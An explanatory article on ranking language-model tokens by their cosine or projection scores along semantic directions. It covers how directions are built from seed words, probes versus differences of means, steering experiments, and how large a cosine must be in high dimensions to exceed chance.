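# Scoring tokens against semantic directions in embedding spaces

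## What does it mean to score a token against a direction?

A language model is a program that predicts text. It first converts its input into numbers by looking up a vector, a fixed list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Scoring tokens against semantic directions is a way of reading meaning from these vectors. A researcher picks a direction in the vector space, such as the one from "cruel" to "kind", and computes how far each token's vector points that way. If the method works, ranking the tokens by score puts "gentle" near the "kind" end and "torture" near the "cruel" end.

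Computer scientists and psychologists developed the method before today's chatbots existed, using word embeddings, which are tables of vectors that a program computes from a large body of text. They used it to study stereotypes and common knowledge. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, now apply it to large language models.

### Tokens and their vectors

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or long word is split into several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA-2. The model stores one vector for each token, the token embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector does not depend on the surrounding text, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a story about a river and in a story about a loan.

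The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text. The vectors that it computes along the way are activations, and these do differ from one text to the next. At the far end stands a second table, the unembedding matrix, which again holds one vector per token. The model multiplies the last activation with each unembedding vector, and the larger the product, the more probable that token is as the next one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this as

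P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the activation for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y. (They call λ(x) an "embedding", which invites confusion with the table at the input.) Some models use one and the same table at both ends.

Most interpretability research studies activations. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, give two reasons to study the embedding tables as well. First, each vector in the tables belongs to one token, which makes a direction easier to interpret. Second, the tables consist of weights, which are fixed after training, so a pattern found there is relevant to every text the model processes. The drawback is that a single token embedding has to represent all the senses of an ambiguous word.

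A word embedding is also a table of vectors, but it is trained differently. GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) has one vector for each whole word, fitted to counts of how often words occur near each other. The finished model consists only of these vectors. A token embedding is the bottom layer of a much larger network, and training adjusts all the layers together only to predict the next token. Later layers can supply whatever the table lacks, so there is less reason to expect a language model's table to make sense on its own, and whether it does is an empirical question. Tokens are also not always whole words. Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of the 360 words they wanted to study because the models split them into pieces.

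### Two scores, two rankings

Write t for a token's vector and d for the direction, each a list of n numbers. Their dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

t · d = t₁d₁ + t₂d₂ + … + tₙdₙ

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself:

‖t‖ = √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

From these come the two scores in common use. The projection score divides the dot product by the length of the direction. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the token's vector too, which leaves the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a number from -1 to 1:

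projection score = (t · d) / ‖d‖

cosine similarity = (t · d) / (‖t‖ ‖d‖)

Both formulas remove the length of d, so only its orientation matters. Reversing d, from "kind" to "cruel" instead of from "cruel" to "kind", turns the ranking upside down and changes nothing else. The length of t is another matter. Take three dimensions, the direction (1, 0, 0), and two tokens:

| Token | Vector | Length | Projection score | Cosine similarity |
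|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | 0.89 |
| B | (4, 4, 0) | 5.66 | 4 | 0.71 |

B ranks first by projection score, but A ranks first by cosine similarity. B extends farther along the direction, but it extends equally far along the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property, so it points 45 degrees away from the direction. A is short but points only 27 degrees away.

Whether cosine similarity or the projection score gives the right ranking depends on what vector length represents in the embedding space. If a longer vector means more of the property, cosine similarity discards useful information. If length reflects something irrelevant, such as how common the word is, that factor affects the projection score. Singh (2024) warns of the second problem in the course slides *Natural Language Processing*, noting that vector length biases the dot product.

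Rescaling all word vectors to length one beforehand makes the two scores equal. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) does this. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) describes its score as a plain dot product with the direction, while Kozlowski and colleagues use cosine similarity and call the result a normalized projection. So "projection" in a paper can refer to either score.

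### Why a direction could mean anything

The distributional hypothesis in linguistics gives a reason to expect a direction to have a meaning, though the algebra does not guarantee that it will. The hypothesis holds that the words around a word influence its meaning. If so, a vector that summarises a word's surroundings also summarises part of its meaning, and words with similar meanings should have similar vectors.

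Similarity alone is not enough to rank tokens. Grand and colleagues give the example of dolphins and alligators, which are alike in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in how dangerous they are to us. Positions along several lines through the space, such as one for size and another for danger, can express all of this, whereas a single distance between the two vectors cannot.

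Pennington and colleagues show where such lines could come from. In a corpus of six billion tokens they counted the neighbours of "ice" and "steam". "Solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about twelve times as probable near "steam" as near "ice". For "water", which goes with both, the ratio of the two probabilities was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it was 0.96. The ratio thus picks out the property on which the two words differ and cancels the rest. They then designed GloVe so that a difference between two word vectors would encode this ratio:

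(ice − steam) · k = log [ P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) ]

Here k is the vector of the neighbouring word. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2.2 for "solid", -2.5 for "gas", 0.3 for "water" and almost zero for "fashion". Dividing these values by the length of ice − steam gives projection scores on a direction from steam to ice. GloVe fits the equation only approximately, and the equation uses a second set of vectors for neighbours, whereas researchers who rank words usually use one set. Still, the equation shows how subtracting one word's vector from another's could isolate a property.

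The same reasoning yields the best-known fact about word embeddings. Suppose that replacing "king" with "queen" changes the odds of every neighbouring word by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman". Then king − queen must equal man − woman, and rearranging gives

king − man + woman ≈ queen

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this strong supposition from a simpler model, in which a word is a set of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine) and each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. If the word vectors in this model are fitted to the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, each attribute contributes a fixed vector, a word's vector is the sum of its attributes' contributions, and analogies hold exactly.

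Real words don't fit this model exactly, but its analogies survive added noise and the removal of most of the possible words. The model also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies persist in real embeddings even after researchers delete the word pairs that exemplify them from the corpus, so a gender direction does not depend on texts that mention kings and queens together.

Language models do not count neighbouring words, so they need a separate argument. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives one for a simplified mathematical model of text, in which directions for concepts arise as a by-product of learning next-token probabilities, whatever the architecture. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such proofs cover only the last step of the computation, where the final activation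 is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. Unless the model uses the same table for input and output, the theory makes concept directions in the input embeddings more plausible but does not guarantee them.

### From analogies to language models

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found these regularities in word vectors taken from the input weights of a small neural language model with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. Today these vectors would be called token embeddings, with each token a whole word. They tested the vectors on 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". To answer, they computed saw − see + return and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Their best vectors got 39.6% right, compared with 16.5% for the best vectors from an older technique, latent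 semantic analysis, and a small fraction of one percent for guessing.

GloVe reached 75% the following year on a different, larger set of questions. But the king and queen example makes the method look more reliable than it is. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe's accuracy fell below 30% on a later benchmark that covers more kinds of relation.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the difference between two word vectors to rank many words, rather than to find the one word that completes an analogy. They took word vectors trained on Google News articles, subtracted "he" from "she", and scored occupations against the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were nearest to "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were nearest to "he". They also found that the differences within gendered word pairs are not parallel in practice, so they combined ten pairs into one gender direction.

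Grand and colleagues extended the method to 17 properties, such as size, danger and wealth, and to categories from animals to cities. Kozlowski and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrices of large language models, including Google's Gemma 3. They used 28 directions based on the rating scales of the semantic differential, a questionnaire technique from 1950s psychology.

The use of directions in language models rests on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. In Park and colleagues' informal version, a model represents high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English, as directions in a vector space. Lee and colleagues trace the term's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, whose claim they state as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". They count two new papers using the term in 2022 and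 447 in 2025.

Those papers do not all mean the same thing by it. A strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version that some are. Park and colleagues separate three further senses:

- Pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", all differ along one common line.
- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can read the concept off.
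- Adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them out linearly, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Researchers have tested several of them, with mixed results. Lee and colleagues argue that any such claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside the model, the feature and the data. For a ranking of token embeddings, that place is the input embedding table, before the first layer.

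### Three claims that a ranking may support

If a ranking of tokens from "cruel" to "kind" looks right, a researcher might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that the vectors carry information about kindness. This holds if the direction sorts words by kindness better than chance, provided that the words tested were not used to compute it. It holds even if the direction tracks pleasantness and sorts the words correctly only because kind words tend to be pleasant, just as a person's shoe size carries information about their height.

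A stronger claim is that the score measures kindness as people understand it. For this to be true, the score must agree with human judgements, and the agreement must not come from some other property that correlates with kindness. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations on the difference between "softball" and "football", and found "bookkeeper", "receptionist" and "waitress" near the softball end. They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", so naming the direction after the two sports would mislead readers about what it measures.

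The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction when it produces text. This claim does not apply to GloVe, which does not produce text. For a language model, it is often the claim of most interest, but no ranking can establish it, no matter how well it matches human opinion, because a network may contain information that its later layers never use. Testing the claim requires an intervention. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the token embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" and measured whether the model became more likely to call winter kind than cruel.

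Two of these claims resemble senses of the linear representation hypothesis that Park and colleagues list, since a probe tests whether information is present and adding a vector tests whether the model uses it. Their list has no counterpart to the claim that a direction agrees with human understanding. A model might well rely on a direction that blends kindness with beauty and softness, a combination English has no word for. It would then be true that the model uses the direction, but wrong to call it "kindness".

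## How is a direction found?

Both scoring formulas need a direction as input. To find one, a researcher picks seed words, words that exemplify the property, and combines their vectors. Methods range from using a single word's vector to fitting a direction to hundreds of human ratings.

### From one word to two opposites

The simplest recipe uses one word's vector as the direction:

d = kind

If the direction is the vector for "kind", tokens rank by their similarity to that word. But the vector also reflects the word's part of speech and topic. "Cruel" shares much of this with "kind", since both describe how people treat each other, so it may score higher than "table" even though it belongs at the bottom of the scale.

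Subtracting the vector of an opposite deals with this problem:

d = kind − cruel

The main advantage of two poles over one is that subtraction cancels what the two words share and leaves the property on which they differ, as with "ice" and "steam" in GloVe.

A direction taken from a single word pair also reflects differences specific to that pair. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the step from "king" to "queen" could represent a change from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next lower one.

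A recent method returns to using one pole, but describes it with a phrase instead of a single word. To find a direction for sweetness, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting conceptual spaces from LLMs using prototype embeddings*, compute a vector for a phrase such as "a very sweet food". They then train the model further so that these vectors line up with the properties they should represent, and they find this highly effective. The method requires a model that turns a whole phrase into one vector, so it does not work on a table of token embeddings alone.

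### Averaging several pairs

With N pairs of opposites, where aⱼ and bⱼ are the vectors of the j-th pair, Kozlowski and colleagues compute

d = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) / ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖

Each direction comes from ten pairs. What the pairs have in common adds up, while the peculiarities of single pairs point different ways and partly cancel. Dividing each difference by its length gives every pair the same weight, so a pair with an unusually long difference cannot dominate.

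Nguyen and Leng derive this formula from a statistical model. They treat each normalised difference x as a noisy observation of a true direction μ, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ μ · x), which is roughly a bell curve for directions. The constant κ sets how tightly the observations cluster. The joint density of N independent observations is proportional to exp(κ μ · (x₁ + … + x_N)), which is largest when μ points in the same direction as their sum, and therefore their mean. The derivation assumes that the errors scatter evenly around the true direction. If all the positive seed words are also more common than their opposites, averaging preserves that difference too.

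This example of the method uses two seed pairs with invented three-entry vectors: kind = (5, 4, 6) with cruel = (1, 1, 6), and loving = (7, 2, 8) with hateful = (-1, 2, 2).

1. Subtract within each pair. This gives kind − cruel = (4, 3, 0) and loving − hateful = (8, 0, 6).
2. Divide each difference by its length, 5 and 10. This gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6).
3. Take the mean, d = (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which has length 0.906.
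4. Compute the cosine similarity of each token with d. For gentle = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.5 and the token's length is 3, so the score is 2.5 / (3 × 0.906) = 0.92.

| Token | Vector | Cosine with d | Cosine with "kind" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | (2, 1, 2) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| table | (3, -4, -4) | 0.00 | -0.44 |
| torture | (-2, -1, 2) | -0.48 | -0.08 |

The direction correctly ranks "torture" last. Similarity to "kind" alone ranks "table" last, because "torture" and "kind" both have a positive third entry. "Cruel" also has a positive third entry, and its cosine with "kind" is 0.83. Without step 2, the second pair would count twice as much as the first. The direction would be (6, 1.5, 3) and "torture" would score -0.36, but the ranking would stay the same.

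Principal component analysis is another way to combine pairs. It finds the line along which the differences extend farthest:

d = the vector u of length one for which Σⱼ (u · (aⱼ − bⱼ))² is largest

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined their ten gender pairs in this way. The formula squares each term, so u and −u fit equally well and the researcher has to choose the sign. Standard software also subtracts the mean of the data first, which here would remove what the pairs have in common. Entering each pair in both orders avoids this, because the mean is then zero.

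Nguyen and Leng compared principal components with their own sums of normalised differences, both computed from activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, they added a male-to-female direction and a lowercase-to-uppercase direction to the activations at the last layer. The sums shifted the output towards "queen" and "King", as intended, while the principal components shifted it the opposite way. A wrong sign could explain this result, but it would not explain why a French-to-Spanish component made "King" more probable relative to "king" in a third test. They also used directions to pick the true answer to a question from several options. The sums did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 62.3% across three sizes of LLaMA-2, compared with 60.7% for the principal components.

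When the seed words do not come in pairs, a researcher can average each list separately:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean vector of the words with the property, and μ⁻ is the mean vector of the words without it or with its opposite. The lists may differ in length. For size, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of their later study, averaged all nine differences between the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge" and those for "small", "little" and "tiny", which gives the same result as subtracting one mean from the other. A single pair is noisy. A single difference had an average cosine of only 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.10 with the mean for a different property.

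Interpretability researchers use the same formula on activations, for example from true and false statements. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, change the balance between the two means. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning about a question, copied each into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was then right. For each question they computed

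d = μ⁺ − βμ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean of the activations that led to the right answer and μ⁻ the mean of the rest. With β = 0 this uses one pole, and with β = 1 it is the usual difference. They then rotated one activation of the direct-answer run to point along d. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, β = 0.5 worked best, with 85% right answers, compared with 83% for β = 0.75, 80% for β = 0 and 46% without any rotation. Computing d requires knowing the right answer, so this is not a way to answer new questions. The directions were also specific to their questions: averaging them over a whole task left accuracy at 46%.

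### Fitting a direction to labels or ratings

A linear probe starts from the same two lists but looks for the direction that best tells them apart. In its most common form, logistic regression, it estimates the probability that a token with vector t has the property as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · t + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of w. The direction is then d = w.

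A close relative, Fisher's linear discriminant, has an explicit formula:

d = Σ⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how the entries of the vectors vary together among words on the same list. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which words on the same list differ a lot, because differences in those directions are poor evidence of the property.

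If people have rated words on a scale, say from 1 for cruel to 7 for kind, a researcher can fit the ratings rᵢ themselves. Ridge regression picks the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (rᵢ − w · tᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

and again d = w. Ratings carry more information than labels, because they also separate the mildly kind from the very kind. The term with α penalises long weight vectors. Without it, a model with more entries per vector than there are rated words can usually reproduce every rating exactly, even if the ratings are random, and this overfitting is the main risk of fitted directions.

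The penalty also links this recipe to the simpler ones. As α grows, w turns towards Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)(tᵢ − t̄), where r̄ and t̄ are the means of the ratings and the vectors. This sum weights each word vector by how far the word's rating is above or below the average. If the ratings take only two values, the sum points exactly along the difference of class means.

### Why a probe and a difference of means can disagree

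Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the disagreement for recordings of brain activity, and the same mathematics applies to embeddings. Suppose each vector has two entries,

x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

where s is the property of interest, such as kindness, and n is something irrelevant, such as formality. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, a probe with weights (1, -1) recovers the property perfectly. But raising s by one, with n unchanged, adds one to x₁ and nothing to x₂, so it moves the vector along (1, 0). The difference of class means also points along (1, 0), provided that both classes are equally formal on average. The cosine between (1, -1) and (1, 0) is 1/√2, or 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees.

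The weight on x₂ is large because x₂ cancels the formality in x₁, even though x₂ contains nothing about kindness. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (-1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first entry. But the two entries are correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), which gives the irrelevant entry twice the weight of the relevant one. Scores with these weights have a correlation of 0.92 with the class labels, compared with 0.83 for the first entry alone. The cosine between the weights and the difference of means is 0.45.

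Haufe and colleagues call the weights w a filter and the direction in which the property moves the data a pattern. For a single property, they show how to compute the pattern a from the filter:

a ∝ Σₓ w

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data. In the kindness example, if s and n are independent with variances S and N, the rows of Σₓ are (S + N, N) and (N, N). Multiplying by (1, -1) gives (S, 0), which points along (1, 0) as it should. Filter and pattern coincide if the entries of the vectors are uncorrelated and vary equally, because Σₓ then only rescales w.

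*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that for Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is exactly the difference of class means. Probes trained on real activations come close to this. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 probes to predict which of the activations they had copied would lead to the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's weights was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the angle between pattern and weights in real models can be much larger than 45 degrees.

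The filter is better for ranking tokens, because its score follows s and ignores n. The pattern (1, 0) scores tokens by s + n, so it may place a formal token above a kinder but informal one. An intervention should change the vector as a change in the property would, so the pattern is better for that purpose. Moving a vector along the filter, by (1, -1), raises s by two but also lowers n by one, which makes the token both kinder and less formal.

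Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three language models using a family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the difference of means:

d = (Σ + αI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

I is the identity matrix, and a larger α brings d closer to the difference of means. They computed directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment from activations. The best directions for detection took the covariance into account. With these, a random text with the property outscored a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. Steering means adding a direction to activations to change the output. In all six combinations of model and property, the best directions for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best directions for detection did. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when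 both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means.

The pattern is not always the better choice for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes experiments on conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. The difference of means separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.16 for success, while steering with an average of four probes, one per conflict, scored 0.53. The theory describes how a property and the data vary together, but a network's later layers may react differently to an altered vector.

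Probes have an advantage for ranking only if they have enough examples to estimate and cancel irrelevant variation. Ten pairs of antonyms are far too few in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a difference of means is a good choice for ranking tokens when the direction comes from a short list of seed words.

### A catalogue of 732 directions

Most studies choose a few properties by hand. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, instead built a large set of directions from a dictionary of opposites so they could compare how different communities use words. For example, "soft" may be much more negative in sports than in talk about toy animals. They trained a word embedding on general text, continued training on text from one community, and then scored words by cosine similarity along many directions.

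They took every pair of antonyms from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and filtered the list in several steps:

- They dropped words in other languages and entries of more than one word.
- Where two pairs differed only by a synonym, such as empower–prohibit and empower–forbid, they kept one.
- They asked crowd workers "Do these two words have opposite meanings?" and kept the pairs for which a majority agreed. This removed errors such as "5" and "3".
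- They removed pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.4 with each other, such as advisedly–accidentally and purposely–accidentally.
- They discarded words missing from their embedding, which was trained on Google News.

This left 732 pairs. The absolute cosine between two of the resulting directions averages 0.062, so few of them duplicate each other.

Since a single pair is noisy, An and colleagues also expand each pole automatically. They find the words closest to each pole word in the embedding, average their vectors with the pole word's, and subtract one average from the other. In a test of separating positive from negative words, where chance is 50, expansion with ten neighbours raised the average score from 78.2 to 80.6. The gain may be modest because a word's neighbours can include its opposite, as with "kind" and "cruel" in the invented example above.

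### Growing a list of seed words

Some properties have no opposite. In 2024, a researcher built directions in the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model, for 16 figures from the tarot, such as the Hermit and the Magician. The researcher chose them as well-documented cultural archetypes, with the aim of moving ordinary tokens along these directions and seeing how the model would define them. A chatbot supplied and vetted the seed words:

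1. The researcher asked GPT-4 for 100 words that fit one card better than any other card in the set.
2. Words that matched one of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens, ignoring capitals and leading spaces, went on a list. The researcher repeated the request until the list held 250 tokens that GPT-4 judged clearly relevant.
3. A linear probe trained with this list gave a first direction in the 4,096-dimensional embedding space.
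4. The researcher found the 500 tokens not yet on the list that had the highest cosine similarity to the direction, and added those that ChatGPT judged clearly relevant.
5. The researcher trained a new probe on the longer list and went back to step 4.

After each round, the researcher replaced a token with a vector along the new direction and had GPT-J define that vector. The researcher stopped when the definitions no longer changed noticeably.

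The loop finds relevant tokens that neither the researcher nor the chatbot would have thought of. But every new candidate comes from near the current direction, so the loop misses relevant tokens elsewhere in the space, and a bias in the first 250 tokens can reinforce itself. The stopping rule depends on the researcher's impression of the definitions, with no held-out words to test the direction. The researcher suspected that the mean of the listed token embeddings would have worked as well as the probe. The low cosines between weights and patterns in other models are a reason to check this, since the two methods could give quite different directions from the same list.

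## How large must a cosine be to mean anything?

In the three-dimensional example above, "gentle" scored 0.92 on a direction for kindness. Token embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and their scores are usually much closer to zero. Whether a score of 0.1 indicates an association or is only noise depends on how large cosines get by chance.

### Random vectors in many dimensions

Let d be a fixed direction in n dimensions, and let v be a unit vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the whole space leaves every angle unchanged, so we can assume that d lies along the first coordinate axis. The cosine between v and d is then v₁, the first entry of v.

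The mean of v₁ is zero, because v and −v are equally probable. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives its typical size from symmetry. The squared entries of v add up to 1, and no axis differs from any other, so each squared entry averages 1/n. Therefore

standard deviation of cos(v, d) = 1/√n

The cosine between a random vector and d has a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions this is 0.58. In 384 dimensions it is 0.051, so most random vectors are within a few degrees of a right angle to d. In GPT-J, where n = 4,096, it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

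*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact probability density of a random cosine z in n dimensions, which is proportional to (1 − z²)^((n−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines from -1 to 1 are equally likely. For GPT-J the exponent is over 2,000, and the density at 0.1 is about a billionth of the density at zero. When n is large, the distribution is almost exactly normal (a bell curve), so 99.7% of random cosines are within three standard deviations of zero, or ±0.047 for GPT-J.

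But people reading a ranking look at the top tokens rather than typical ones. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by 4.1 standard deviations about once in 50,000 draws, so the highest of 50,257 random cosines, one for each of GPT-J's tokens, should be slightly higher than that, about 0.065. Even a meaningless direction therefore has a top token that scores about four standard deviations above the mean, and the tokens near the top may look related.

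This estimate assumes that the tokens' cosines are independent and that the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. GPT-J's embeddings are not independent in this way. The researchers MW and JB found that the centroid (the mean of all token embeddings) is 1.72 from the origin, while most tokens are only about 1.0 from the centroid. The embeddings therefore share a large offset, which moves all their cosines with a given direction up or down together. The 0.065 figure is a better guide for embeddings with the centroid subtracted.

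### Effective dimension

Researchers compute a semantic direction from the embeddings of seed words, so it tends to lie where embeddings vary most. Other tokens also vary most there, so the cosines they have with it by chance are larger than the 1/√n expected for a random direction. The uneven spread of embeddings would not matter if the direction were truly random, because a random direction has the same distribution of cosines with every fixed vector.

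The usual correction replaces n with an effective dimension, also called the participation ratio:

n_eff = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Here λ₁ to λₙ are the variances of the centred embeddings along their principal components. n_eff equals n if all the variances are equal, and 1 if one direction holds all the variance. Without centring, the shared offset dominates the result, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes.

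*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) proves that the cosine between two independent vectors from the same mean-zero distribution has standard deviation 1/√n_eff when all vectors have the same length. The squared dot product averages λ₁² + … + λₙ², and the squared length averages λ₁ + … + λₙ. The squared cosine is the squared dot product divided by both squared lengths, so it averages 1/n_eff. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is the square root of that value. Real embeddings vary in length, so for them the formula is approximate.

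If half of the variance lies in 100 of 4,096 dimensions and the other half is spread evenly over the rest, the effective dimension is only 390. Real models are less extreme. Gröger and colleagues sampled 5,000 embeddings per model and computed effective dimensions of 1,713 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 1,430 for Vicuna 7B, which both have 4,096 dimensions, and 830 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 3,584. Variance looks less evenly spread in a sample than in the full embedding table, so the true values are probably somewhat higher. Across the full tables, cosines between tokens had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03.

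A researcher can also measure the effective dimension directly, as the inverse of the variance of cosines between random pairs of centred embeddings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, measured it for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors after whitening, which makes their spread equal in all directions. They got 310, close to the 300 that the theory predicts.

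The effective dimension makes a large difference to what a score means:

| Effective dimension | Standard deviation | Highest of 50,257 by chance | A cosine of 0.1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.065 | 6.4 |
| 1,430 | 0.026 | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| 390 | 0.051 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The last row is plausible. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports effective dimensions of 98 to 107 for a model's token tables, averaged over its first five layers.

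The third column is only a rough guide, because the effective dimension corrects the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution. The normal approximation requires that no single coordinate dominate the dot product, a condition *Axis Tour* (2024) states formally. Where a few directions dominate, extreme cosines are more common than the table suggests.

Most tokens are unrelated to any given property, so most scores in a ranking are about as large as chance would produce. These scores lie close together, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) points out that small amounts of noise easily reorder them. The difference between rank 20,000 and rank 30,000 usually means nothing.

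### Room for more properties than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for at most n directions at exact right angles to each other. If small overlaps are acceptable, it has room for far more. Draw k random directions. They form about k²/2 pairs, and the probability that a given pair has a cosine beyond ±ε is at most about 2 exp(−nε²/2). The expected number of bad pairs therefore stays below one as long as

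k < exp(nε²/4)

For n = 4,096, this allows 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and 10 billion at ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.05 it allows only 13, fewer than the 4,096 directions that can be exactly orthogonal, so choosing directions at random works poorly when the tolerance is small.

Many more vectors fit within a given cosine limit when they are placed carefully rather than at random. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, used an optimisation program to place 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions with no cosine beyond ±0.083, whereas the formula for random vectors guarantees about four. Nobody knows the maximum for such dimensions, because the question is related to the unsolved problem of packing spheres as densely as possible.

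In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimates that LLaMA-2 7B has room for 40 million nearly orthogonal directions. The estimate depends heavily on the formula used to extrapolate from optimised sets of at most 32,000 vectors; a simpler formula that fits those sets almost as well gives 2.2 billion. The tolerance for "nearly orthogonal", 0.0645, is the mean cosine between the model's token embeddings plus two standard deviations. Random vectors would give 0.031 by the same measure, so the trained embeddings are less orthogonal than random ones, contrary to Guha's conclusion that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance would. Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and that room for a direction does not show that the model uses it.

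Elhage and others proposed in 2022 that networks exploit this room to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. The price is interference. Suppose a vector is a sum of property directions of length one, x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, where each x is the strength of a property. Reading off the strength of property 1 with a dot product gives

x₁ + x₂(f₂ · f₁) + x₃(f₃ · f₁) + …

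All terms after x₁ are error. If m other properties are present at strength 1 and their directions are random, the error is typically about √(m/n). In 4,096 dimensions, the error is tolerable with 20 other properties (0.07) but too large with 1,000 (0.49). Superposition therefore works only if each text or token has few of the possible properties. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that, under this condition, a model can store and read out a number of features that grows exponentially with its dimension.

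Interference from crowding makes even a perfect direction for kindness give slightly wrong scores. But some directions overlap for a different reason. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that related properties, such as softness and kindness, have overlapping directions because they are related in human thought.

### Baselines from the model's own embeddings

Formulas give a first impression, but a researcher with the embedding table can measure chance directly. Which baseline is appropriate depends on the claim.

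To check whether a score is higher than an arbitrary direction would produce, the researcher can draw random directions with the same covariance as the embeddings:

1. Subtract the centroid from every token embedding.
2. Multiply each embedding by its own random number from a normal distribution and add up the results. The sum is a random direction that favours the same dimensions as the embeddings do.
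3. Score all tokens against this direction and record the highest cosine.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and compare the highest cosine on the real direction with the thousand recorded ones.

This needs no assumption about even spread or independent tokens, since the simulation uses the real embeddings throughout.

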